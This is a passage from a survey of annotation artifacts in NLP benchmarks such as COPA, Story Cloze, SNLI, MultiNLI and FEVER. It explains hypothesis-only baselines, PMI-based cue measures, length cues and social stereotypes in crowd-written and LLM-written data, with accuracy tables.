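A word that carries no information about the right ending should have a productivity near 50%. In the training questions, "a" had a productivity of 57.5% and "the" had 38.8%, so both are weak cues. The figure for "the" means 33 questions out of 85, and 85 flips of a fair coin would land that far from half about one time in twenty. But a model can combine many weak cues, and a rule against names and slang does not balance the use of articles between right and wrong endings.

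Kavumba and colleagues next asked whether models that see the premise also use the cues. They called a test question Easy if the alternatives-only model got it right in all three of its training runs, and Hard otherwise. BERT scored 83.9% on the 190 Easy questions and 71.9% on the 310 Hard ones, while RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. An older statistical method that never trained on COPA also did 6.3 points better on the Easy questions, so they seem to be somewhat easier for other reasons. RoBERTa's gap was also 6.3 points, so only BERT's 12-point gap is good evidence of reliance on cues.

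### Balanced COPA

Balanced COPA removes word cues from COPA's training questions by pairing each one with a new question that has the same alternatives but a different premise, so that the other alternative is correct. In one original question, the premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the correct cause is "I bleached the shirt", not "I patched the shirt". The new question has the premise "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes patching the correct cause. Five fluent English speakers wrote a new question for each of the 500 originals. Each alternative is right once and wrong once, so no word in the alternatives can predict the answer. People found the new questions slightly harder, answering 97% correctly in a sample of 100, compared with 100% for original questions.

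| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

The gap between Easy and Hard questions disappeared for both BERT and RoBERTa, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of the improvement on Hard questions comes from twice as many training examples. When trained on only 500 balanced questions, BERT got 72.8% and RoBERTa 85.4% on the Hard set, about the same as with the original data.

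Balancing the words did not stop models from using other shortcuts. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, suspected that models were choosing the alternative closest in meaning to the premise. When they added the premise as a third option, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with 59.3% when the third option was a random wrong alternative.

Han and Wang then built a test in which both alternatives are closely related to the premise. For "The accident was my fault", one alternative is a cause ("I was absent-minded") and the other an effect ("I felt guilty"). Each pair appears twice, once with a question about the cause and once about the effect, so again a model can't tell which alternative is right from the words alone. BERT scored 51.5% on this test after training on the original COPA and 51.1% after training on Balanced COPA. RoBERTa fell from 73.0% to 69.2%, and another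 model, ALBERT, from 80.5% to 71.4%. Han and Wang suggest that seeing each pair of alternatives twice made the models rely more on similarity. Penalising a model during training if it preferred the same alternative after they swapped cause and effect raised RoBERTa to 83.9% and ALBERT to 86.7%.

Models now have little room left to improve on COPA. Roemmele and Gordon found that Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 97.6% of the test questions correctly, though they could not rule out that its training data included the questions.

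### How researchers use the Story Cloze Test now

Sharma and colleagues asked researchers to report scores on both versions of the story test. In August 2018, a forum user could not find the new version on the competition page where the paper said it was (rspeer, 2018, *Where is Story Cloze Test 1.5?*). Some later work used both versions, including *EventGround* (2024), a paper on narrative reasoning. It follows what it calls common practice and trains on all but 100 of the labelled validation items, so a model can learn how wrong endings look.

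The original endings are also still used in translation. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) created XStoryCloze by having professionals translate the 2016 validation set into ten languages. The 2017 classifiers were trained on the endings in that set. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* uses the English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi versions, and scores a model by which ending it assigns a higher probability.

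Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tested the language model GPT-3 in a similar way, without training it on the task. When it chose between endings by their probability without the story, it got 51.9% on the Story Cloze Test. With the story and a correction for how probable each ending is anyway, it got 84.0%. On COPA, the scores were 56.0% and 89.2%. So the cues that helped trained classifiers helped GPT-3 little, at least when it chose by the probability of the endings alone. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) also compares probabilities, but gives the model five solved examples first.

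Other recent work avoids using wrong endings written for the test. *GSLM2* includes a second spoken version of the test, in which the wrong ending comes from a different story. If that ending was correct in its own story, writing style can't reveal the answer, but a model may only need to detect the change of topic. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) used 200 of the stories as prompts for language models to continue, and had a Claude model judge which of two continuations was better.

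## Predicting inference labels from the hypothesis alone

SNLI has the same weakness as the Story Cloze Test, because people wrote its hypotheses to fit an answer they already knew. In 2018, three groups independently trained programs to label these hypotheses without the premises, and all three beat the majority baseline by at least 29 points. One group included Suchin Gururangan and Swabha Swayamdipta, along with Roy Schwartz, who had led one of the 2017 studies of story endings, and Samuel Bowman, first author of the paper that introduced SNLI. According to Poliak and colleagues, who formed another group, an unpublished student project had also found that the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

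### Three classifiers, one procedure

All three groups built a partial-input baseline by deleting the premises, and differed only in the classifier they trained on the hypotheses.

To predict labels from hypotheses alone, Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for a majority baseline, which always chooses the most common label. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% on the "matched" test set, which has the same kinds of text as the training data, and 52.3% on the "mismatched" set, which has other kinds. The majority baseline scored about 35% on both. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

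Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used an even simpler method called naive Bayes, which picks the label y with the largest value of

P(y) · P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | y) · … · P(xₙ | y).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the words of the hypothesis, P(y) is the share of training items with label y, and P(xᵢ | y) measures how common the word xᵢ is in hypotheses with that label. This method scored 63.3% on SNLI. It correctly labeled 68% of the entailments and 61% each of the neutral items and contradictions.

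Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a neural network that processes a sentence in both directions and encodes it as a single vector. It reached 69.0% accuracy, only 2 points more than fastText, which uses no word order beyond neighbouring pairs. Most of the information about the label must therefore come from which words a hypothesis contains.

Tsuchiya also tested two networks trained on complete SNLI pairs, replacing every word of the test premises with an unknown-word symbol. One network's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and the other's from 81.4% to 48.6%, but both stayed well above the majority baseline. This suggests that the networks had learned some of the cues in the hypotheses even though they could have used the premises. The evidence is indirect, since a network may behave oddly when given a premise unlike any in its training data.

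Researchers still train hypothesis-only models, now usually starting from a network that has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. The one in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses such a network, ELECTRA, to turn the hypothesis into a vector z. It then calculates the probabilities of the three labels as

p = softmax(Uz + c),

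where softmax converts three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights U, the constants c and normally ELECTRA itself to make −log p small for the correct label. The premise appears nowhere in this calculation.

### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, including three human-judged ones, SICK, MPE and JOCI. SICK consists of image captions and similar sentences, altered by rules. In MPE, the premise is four captions of one image, and the hypothesis is either a simplified fifth caption of the same image or a caption of another. JOCI contains automatically generated common-sense statements, which workers rated from impossible to very likely. Among the recast datasets, DPR covers pronouns and SPR covers the properties of participants in events.

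The majority baseline ranges from 34% to 85% across the ten, so equal gains in points can mean different things. The last column of the table therefore gives the share of the distance to a perfect score that the hypothesis-only model covered:

(hypothesis-only − majority) / (100% − majority).

| Dataset | How it was made | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
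| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% | 53% |
| MultiNLI, matched | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% | 31% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Elicited | (same) | 55.2% | 35.2% | 31% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% | 13% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% | 16% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Add-one RTE | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0% |
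| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% | 61% |
| FrameNet Plus | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% | 9% |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

The scores are for test sets, except that those for MultiNLI are for its development sets.

On SPR, the hypothesis-only model did better than the best published program that was also given the premises, which had scored 80.6%. Each SPR hypothesis names one of 16 properties, such as whether a participant was aware of the event or moved during it. Always giving the most common label overall scores 65.3%. Giving the most common label for each property scores 74.9%, the average of the 16 majority baselines that Poliak and colleagues list for the development data. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.2%, so nearly half of its gain over the 65.3% baseline could come from which property the hypothesis names. The rest must come from information about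 the participant, for instance that experts are sentient.

The conversion rule used to make FrameNet Plus can produce ungrammatical sentences, so Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses to see whether the model was using bad grammar as a cue. Among entailed hypotheses, 88% of those it labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it got wrong. Among hypotheses that were not entailed, the figures were 20% and 38%. In both cases, the model answered "entailed" more often when the sentence was grammatical. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only 50 hypotheses, but it fits the way the dataset was made.

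### The four datasets without a gain

On SICK, MPE, Add-one RTE and DPR, the hypothesis-only model gave every item the most common label, so it matched the majority baseline exactly. These are the four smallest datasets, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the model beat the baseline on every dataset of 25,000 pairs or more. It may have had too little data to learn from, so this result doesn't show that the four datasets contain no cues.

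A word that appears in one hypothesis in a thousand would occur about 550 times in SNLI's training set, so a classifier could measure quite accurately how often it goes with each label. In SICK's training set of 4,500 pairs, the same word would occur four or five times. Even if it nearly always signalled a contradiction, the classifier would have little evidence of it.

DPR most clearly shows that a hypothesis-only model can fail even when the premise is unnecessary. In its item about why people raise dogs, anyone can tell without the premise that the dogs are the obedient ones. The premise only repeats the hypothesis with a pronoun. Poliak and colleagues say this design seems to favour a hypothesis-only model as much as possible. Their model still learned nothing, but the best published program with access to the premises had also learned nothing, scoring 49.5%.

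Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK, where the naive Bayes classifier answered "neutral" for all but 8 of the 4,927 test items. SICK and SNLI both derive from image captions and share most of their vocabulary, so Tsuchiya suggested that the results might differ because people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-made rules produced SICK's. This is plausible, but the difference could also come from the size of SNLI's training set, which is about 120 times as large. The obvious check would be to see whether a classifier trained on just 4,500 SNLI hypotheses still beats the baseline, but none of the three papers reports this.

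Small datasets can reveal strong cues. Schwartz and colleagues needed only 3,366 story endings to train their classifier, so the null result on SICK is some evidence that any cues there are weaker or rarer. But Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier, who found that negation was highly predictive of SICK's labels. The evidence that cues are weaker is better for MPE, because Poliak and colleagues also counted individual words in that dataset and found them much less tied to particular labels than in SNLI.

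### Are elicited datasets the worst?

The two elicited datasets show large gains, and the judged ones show small gains or none. This doesn't establish that elicitation is the worst method, because none of the judged datasets has more than 30,000 pairs, and nobody knows how well a hypothesis-only model would do on one the size of SNLI. The two fairly large recast datasets give conflicting results. The gain on SPR is slightly larger than on MultiNLI in percentage points, and as a share of the possible gain it is larger than even SNLI's.

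Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. Their comparison shows that a dataset can have a large hypothesis-only score even if people didn't write its hypotheses to fit a label. SNLI remains the clearest example of cues that come from the writing task, since much of SPR's predictability reflects facts about people and things. Scores are lower on MultiNLI, which suggests that a wider range of source texts may help, as Poliak and colleagues note, though a gain of 20 points is still large.

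They recommended that papers introducing a dataset report a hypothesis-only baseline, and that papers introducing a model compare it with a version of the same model that sees only the hypothesis. The model comparison takes more work but is more informative, because a better model can find cues that a weaker one misses, as BERT did in the story endings.

### Claims without evidence

In fact verification, a program receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. This is inference with the claim as the hypothesis and the evidence as the premise, so the natural baseline is a model that sees only the claim.

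*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from. FEVER therefore mixes elicited and judged data. Although the labels come from independent annotators, a writer who deliberately makes a sentence false has already largely determined its label.

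The separate labelling did not prevent cues. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 33.3%. This was about 8 points below NSMN, a leading system that used the evidence. They also found that refuted claims often contained phrases such as "did not", and attributed this to how people had altered the original sentences.

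BERT might also have done well because it knew which claims were true, since its earlier training had included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with InferSent, which had no such training. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from ordinary text and 54.1% with random ones, so knowledge in the word vectors added about 3 points. Even with random vectors, the model beat the majority baseline by almost 21 points. It could have learned some facts from the training claims, but world knowledge seems unlikely to be the main reason for its success.

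*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) gives similar results for RoBERTa and adds a comparison with another dataset:

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported or refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Liar-Plus | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| Liar-Plus, two labels | 72.6% | 70.5% |

On FEVER, the evidence clearly helps. Without it, the model is better at telling supported from refuted claims than at the full task, even allowing for the higher chance level of 50%. This makes sense because the full task also requires judging whether there is enough evidence, which depends mostly on the evidence itself. On Liar-Plus, the model does better without the second text, which isn't evidence that could settle the claim, so a score on Liar-Plus can't measure the ability to check a claim against evidence.

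*FEVEROUS* (2021), which presents a successor to FEVER, follows the recommendation and reports that a claim-only model reached 58% on its data, just 2 points above the majority baseline. The paper also looks for patterns in the evidence, which a claim-only model cannot detect, and finds that evidence was somewhat more likely to support the claim if it was the first item on its Wikipedia page.

Cues in the evidence can be much stronger. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) examined how datasets produce items with the label "not enough information". One easy way is to pair a claim with a placeholder stating that there is no evidence. Another is to pair it with a passage on the same subject that doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Qiu, Han and Huang built several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in the evidence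 for these items.

Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's "not enough information" answers that are correct with the share of items with that label that it identifies. A network trained on placeholders had a perfect F1 of 1 when the test items also had placeholders. When the test items had related but insufficient passages, its F1 was 0 because it never gave the correct answer. Both results held for three different networks, in five training runs each.

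The claims were comparable in every version, so a claim-only baseline, which can detect cues only in the claims, would not have revealed this failure. A dataset that passes a claim-only test may still need an evidence-only test, or a check like this one that changes only the evidence.

### Cues in translation

With newer inference datasets, a hypothesis-only model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the dataset's quality. *AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this because it evaluated different models on the same test items. Translators put up to 750 test items from XNLI, a multilingual extension of MultiNLI, into each of ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua and Guaraní. Cues in the original hypotheses might therefore have survived translation.

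Ebrahimi and colleagues tested XLM-R, a network trained on text in 100 languages, in three ways. In the first, they trained it on English examples and tested it directly on the new languages. In the second, they trained it on examples machine-translated into each language. In the third, they machine-translated the test items into Spanish and used a version trained on Spanish. The table gives average accuracy over the ten languages. Chance accuracy is about 33.3%.

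| Method | Hypothesis only | With the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Train on English | 33.4% | 38.5% |
| Translate the training examples | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| Translate the test items | 40.2% | 40.2% |

The hypotheses contain cues, since a model trained on translated hypotheses beat chance by 11 points (second row). The first row shows no sign of these cues, although the test items are the same, because that model was trained on English and could barely process the new languages.

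The last row shows that a complete model's score can be misleading. The model scored 40.2% with translated test items, higher than with training on English alone, but the premises added nothing on average, and in five of the ten languages the model did better without them. Translation appears to have preserved some of the cues in the hypotheses while losing much of the connection between the two sentences.

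### SEA-NLI: an untrained model as a test

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, raises the question of whether the training step can be skipped. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote the premises and hypotheses, and native speakers checked and corrected them. In one example, a man buys a "Golden Pillow" from a Thai fruit stall. The hypothesis that he bought a bedding item is a contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. The dataset has 1,443 normal and 717 hard items, each in English and a regional language.

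Chomphooyod and colleagues knew about the cues in earlier datasets and tried to keep them out of SEA-NLI. For example, they told GPT-5.2 not to make contradictions by simply adding "not", and to keep the hypotheses for each premise similar in length. To check for remaining cues, they gave only the hypotheses to two versions of Google's Gemma model. The F1 scores, averaged over the three labels and weighted by label frequency, were between 21% and 29%. They compared this with 33.3% for random guessing and concluded that SEA-NLI is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

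The scores do not support that conclusion, because nobody trained these models on SEA-NLI hypotheses. Chomphooyod and colleagues ran their chat models zero-shot, with an instruction but no labelled examples. A classifier learns a dataset's cues from many labelled hypotheses. Without those examples, a model can exploit a cue only if it matches something the model learned elsewhere, such as a fact about the world or a pattern common in other datasets.

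Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model, on related but insufficient evidence. Without training, its average F1 was 0.79. After training on data with placeholders, its F1 fell to 0.05. The cue was the same in both cases, but the model came to depend on it only through training. The story-ending results are consistent with this, since the cues that worked well for trained classifiers were of little use to GPT-3.

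Nor does an F1 below 33.3% mean that a model did worse than chance. Suppose that a model answers "neutral" every time, which is a sensible reply when there is no premise. On a balanced set, it is right a third of the time. Its F1 for "neutral" is

2 · (1/3) · 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5,

and its F1 for each of the other labels is 0, so the average is only 16.7%. SEA-NLI's normal set is balanced, and the two models scored between 20.9% and 23.7% on it. They may well have given the same answer to most items.

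Another of the designers' checks found a length cue that these scores did not reveal. For each premise, they labelled the longest hypothesis as entailment, the middle one as contradiction and the shortest as neutral. This rule got an F1 of 39.0% on the normal set without using the content of any sentence. Although it has the advantage of comparing three hypotheses at once, its score shows that the hypotheses still carry some information about their labels. On the hard set the rule got 54.0%, which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute to the large number of entailments there.

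A low zero-shot score shows that the two Gemma models can't guess SEA-NLI's labels without the premises, which helps in interpreting their scores on the full task. Testing the dataset itself would require training a classifier on some of the hypotheses and scoring it on others, keeping all the hypotheses for a given premise on the same side of the split. With only 2,160 items, even that could miss weak cues, as SICK shows. The designers trained a simple word-based classifier while building SEA-NLI and used it to remove easy items, but the check they report on the finished hypotheses uses the Gemma models zero-shot.

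## How writing instructions turn into word and length cues

Many of the cues in SNLI's hypotheses match the instructions that the workers read, and some match a single example about two dogs.

### The example that every worker saw

The instructions from Bowman and colleagues gave one sample sentence per label for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", and each sample shows a quick way to write a sentence that fits its label. The entailment sample, "There are animals outdoors", removes detail by dropping the number and changing "dogs" to "animals" and "a field" to "outdoors". The neutral sample, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", adds a purpose. The contradiction sample, "The pets are sitting on a couch", replaces running with sitting, which the dogs can't do at the same time.

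Gururangan and colleagues found the same methods throughout SNLI, and sometimes the same words. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of its entailments.

Later counts link these echoes to the entailment label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted pairs of neighbouring words in SNLI's training set. "Are outdoors" occurs 1,214 times, 89% of them in entailments. "There are", which opens the sample true sentence, occurs 10,653 times, 65% of them in entailments.

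Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because every worker saw the same example, so there is no comparison group. Many of the photographs show people or dogs outside, so some workers would surely have written "outdoors" anyway.

### Measuring a give-away word

A give-away word is one whose presence makes one label much more probable than the others. Poliak and colleagues looked for such words by calculating, for each word w and label l,

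p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

where count(w) is the number of hypotheses that contain the word and count(w, l) is the number of those that have the label. In their list for SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 108 times and has a p(l | w) of 0.88 for contradiction, so about 95 of the 108 are contradictions. The three labels are about equally common, so a word that had nothing to do with the label would score about 0.33.

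Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ].

Here p(w, l) is how often the word and the label occur together, and p(w) · p(l) is how often they would do so if they were independent. Since p(w, l) / p(w) equals p(l | w), the formula reduces to log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]. For "sleeping" and contradiction, this is log (0.88 / 0.333) = 0.97, using natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about the label. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, or 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

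Rare words can reach this maximum by luck. Poliak and colleagues list "opposing" with only five uses, all in entailments, which gives it a higher PMI (1.10) than "sleeping". But if labels had nothing to do with words, about one in 81 words with five uses would have the same label every time (3 × (1/3)⁵). SNLI has tens of thousands of distinct words, so this would happen often.

To avoid rewarding such accidents, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI, a method called add-100 smoothing. With three equally common labels, PMI then becomes

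log [ 3 · (count(w, l) + 100) / (count(w) + 300) ].

With Poliak and colleagues' counts, smoothing reduces the PMI of "opposing" from 1.10 to 0.03 and that of "sleeping" from 0.97 to 0.36. Words with larger counts lose much less. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found "sleeping" 1,747 times in a third of SNLI's training set, 84% of them in contradictions. Smoothing lowers its PMI there from 0.92 to 0.83.

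### Why common words matter more

Suppose that a classifier guesses at random unless a hypothesis contains one particular word, in which case it gives the label that goes with that word. Compared with guessing every time, knowing the word adds about

count(w) · (p(l | w) − 1/3)

correct answers. "Sleeping" adds 59 in Poliak and colleagues' list, while "opposing" adds only 3, even though it never misleads. For this reason, they ranked the give-away words by frequency.

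A weak cue can add more correct answers than a strong one if it is common enough. "In the" occurs 33,127 times in SNLI's training set, and 42% of those hypotheses are contradictions, so by the formula it adds about 2,900 correct answers. "Nobody is" almost always signals a contradiction, but it occurs only 1,784 times and adds about 1,200.

Román Jaimes considers "in the" to be noise. It comes top for contradiction under a standard measure, local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by count(w, l). Román Jaimes proposes multiplying by the logarithm of the count instead:

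log count(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ].

This ranks "nobody is" first and shows much more clearly what the writers were doing. It is less useful for estimating what a classifier can gain, because a classifier can also use the small skew in "in the". But 2,900 is probably too high an estimate of what "in the" adds to other cues, because some of those hypotheses also contain a stronger cue, such as "sleeping", and a classifier can get each hypothesis right only once.

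No single word or phrase improves a classifier's accuracy much. The phrase "is sleeping" adds about 2,000 correct answers in a training set of 550,000, or less than half a percentage point. The 2018 classifiers beat the majority baseline on SNLI by about 30 points or more, so they must have combined many cues. Gururangan and colleagues also note that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, which suggests that the workers used many different shortcuts.

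### Leaving out, adding and replacing

The table shows some of the strongest cues from Román Jaimes's counts.

| Words in the hypothesis | Most frequent label | Occurrences | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a human" | Entailment | 1,236 | 93% |
| "at least" | Entailment | 386 | 93% |
| "an instrument" | Entailment | 803 | 80% |
| "tall human" | Neutral | 587 | 100% |
| "on vacation" | Neutral | 403 | 92% |
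| "trying to" | Neutral | 3,591 | 72% |
| "nobody is" | Contradiction | 1,784 | 100% |
| "watching tv" | Contradiction | 1,119 | 94% |
| "a cat" | Contradiction | 1,718 | 85% |

To write something that must be true, workers often replaced a specific word with a more general one. For example, "guitar" became "instrument", and "beach" became "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and "men" and "women" with "people" or "humans". This was safe because a less specific description of a scene is usually still true.

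A neutral sentence needs a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. Workers added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "first" and "favorite", and reasons or purposes. They also described people in the photographs as brothers or dog owners, and ordinary activities as competitions or birthday parties. Captions rarely give such details, so workers can easily invent them for almost any scene.

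For contradictions, Poliak and colleagues noticed that three of the ten most frequent give-away words are about sleeping ("sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps"). Most captions describe people doing something, so saying that they are asleep contradicts nearly any caption. Four more words in the top ten, "Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty", describe the absence of people or things. "Naked" contradicts any caption that mentions clothes. Cats probably appear often because the captions were about dogs, and swapping one animal for the other is enough to make a sentence false.

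Workers could therefore use nearly the same sentence for many captions. Bowman and colleagues saw a few workers reuse sentences word for word, and an FAQ told workers not to do this. But a worker could write "The man is sleeping" for one caption and "The girls are asleep" for another without breaking this rule, and both sentences contain the same type of cue. Poliak and colleagues note that the task neither guided workers toward less obvious sentences nor rewarded them for writing any.

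Adding a word to a phrase can also change the label it predicts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, looked for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them, that occurred in at least 50 training hypotheses. In SNLI, 96% of the hypotheses with "A human" are entailments, but when one other word comes between "A" and "human", 94% are neutral. Writing "human" removes information from the caption, but a word like "tall" adds a detail that the caption doesn't include. The phrase "tall human" is unusual but appears 587 times, which suggests that a few people used it habitually, though these counts can't show who wrote each hypothesis.

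A simple neural network that used only such patterns got 64.4% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words. On the matched part of MultiNLI, the scores were 52.9% and 49.8%. The best individual cues are also weaker in MultiNLI, especially for entailment. The strongest entailment cue among its frequent words is "Several", at 55%, while "outdoors" reaches 79% in SNLI. MultiNLI's premises come from many kinds of text, so no single general word fits most of them. Negation, however, can contradict almost any text, and 92% of the MultiNLI hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions.

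All of these cues can mislead. One SNLI caption describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm through a toilet seat. The hypothesis, which is labeled entailment, says that a gentleman "with no chest hair" wrangles his way through one. The word "no" is a cue for contradiction and "his way" for neutral, so a classifier that relied on either would get this item wrong.

### Length and overlap

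The same shortcuts affect length, because leaving out detail shortens a sentence and adding detail lengthens it. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. A program that used only length could therefore do better than chance. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI.

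Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length and saw that workers tended to write the shortest sentence that made the label clear. The average hypothesis has 8.3 tokens, and the average premise has 14.1. An entailed hypothesis can be very short because it can state any true part of the caption, whereas a neutral one needs extra words for the new detail.

Some workers seem to have written entailments just by deleting words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues checked how often every word of a hypothesis also appears in its premise. They found this in 8.8% of entailments but in only 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and contradictions. If the labels are equally common, a hypothesis that passes this check is an entailment about 96% of the time:

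8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.96.

That makes overlap a stronger cue than "sleeping", although it applies to only about 3% of SNLI. Measuring overlap requires the premise, so a hypothesis-only model can use only its side effects, such as short length. Hypothesis-only scores therefore don't reflect at least one of the shortcuts available to a model that sees both sentences. Some of the overlap effect is legitimate, because deleting detail from a simple description tends to leave a true one.

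### Cues that don't come from a writer's shortcut

Single words do not explain every hypothesis-only score. In FrameNet Plus, few common words give away the label, and the cue may instead be bad grammar. On the development data, Poliak and colleagues' model predicted "not entailed" for 76% of the hypotheses that were not entailed and for 56% of those that were. The 20-point difference shows that the hypotheses contain a useful cue, though a far weaker one than "Nobody" in SNLI.

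In SPR, the dataset about participants in events, part of the cue is knowledge about the world, and the hypothesis-only model's gain over the majority baseline, which always gives the more common answer, varies greatly between properties. The model scored 88.7% against the baseline's 59.9% on whether a participant was aware of the event, and 94.4% against 76.3% on whether the participant was sentient. It failed on vague participants such as "Some" and "Each side", as one would expect if its answers depended on what the participant was. It gained almost nothing on whether a participant moved (93.5% against 93.2%), but the baseline left little room to improve.

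### Stereotypes in sentences that might be true

A year before the hypothesis-only results, Rudinger, May and Van Durme warned in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (2017) that SNLI's writing task encouraged stereotypes. They also used PMI, but they measured it between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis instead of between a word and a label. A high value means that workers often wrote the hypothesis word after reading a caption that contained the premise word.

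In neutral hypotheses, the words most associated with captions mentioning women included "gossip", "husbands" and "bridesmaids", while those for men included "supervisors", "contractors" and "engineers". Some individual sentences were much worse. One worker read a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca and wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as a sentence that might be true.

Gender stereotypes appeared under all three labels but seemed strongest under neutral. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking for something that merely might be true encourages stereotyped answers. This fits how workers wrote neutral sentences in general, since they had to invent a detail and could use the first plausible one that came to mind. It remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not try other instructions. Some of the associations may also come from the photographs. For example,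 wedding pictures would explain "bridesmaids" but probably not "gossip".

Associations with race and nationality were weaker, partly because workers often contradicted a caption by changing a person's race or nationality, which pushed words for other groups high on the list of associated words. Rudinger and colleagues caution that the weaker associations don't show that racial stereotypes were absent. Gender is easier to see in a photograph, and some groups appeared too rarely for reliable counts.

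These associations are not necessarily cues to the label. If "gossip" were equally common under all three labels, a model could not use the word to predict the label, but it could still learn the stereotype.

### The same instructions given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak tested the instructions on a different kind of writer, large language models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, to write three hypotheses for each caption. The prompt contained the original instructions and dog example, with small changes to get the output in a fixed format. Each model covered a third of the captions in SNLI's training set, which gave 133,629 training pairs per model.

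For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a human worker wrote the false sentence "There are two women in the living room". GPT-4's false sentence was "Two women are swimming in a pool", and Mistral's was "The women are shopping for clothes". GPT-4's true sentence was "People are outdoors".

Proebsting and Poliak checked whether they agreed with the intended labels for 300 pairs from each dataset. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each remaining dataset and, for comparison, on a matching part of the human-written SNLI. One classifier was a naive Bayes model that uses single words, and the other was a BERT network.

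| Writer of the hypotheses | Agreement with the intended label | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

All three machine-written datasets were much easier to label without the premises than SNLI was. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate and also the easiest to predict, so sloppy writing can't be the main reason. From the hypotheses alone, BERT matched the three models' intended labels about as often as Proebsting and Poliak did when they read both sentences. The differences are within the margin of error for 300 pairs. Even when a model's sentence didn't fit the intended label, its wording often showed which label was intended.

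When Proebsting and Poliak limited a naive Bayes classifier to the ten most informative words, it still scored over 60% on each of the machine-written datasets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

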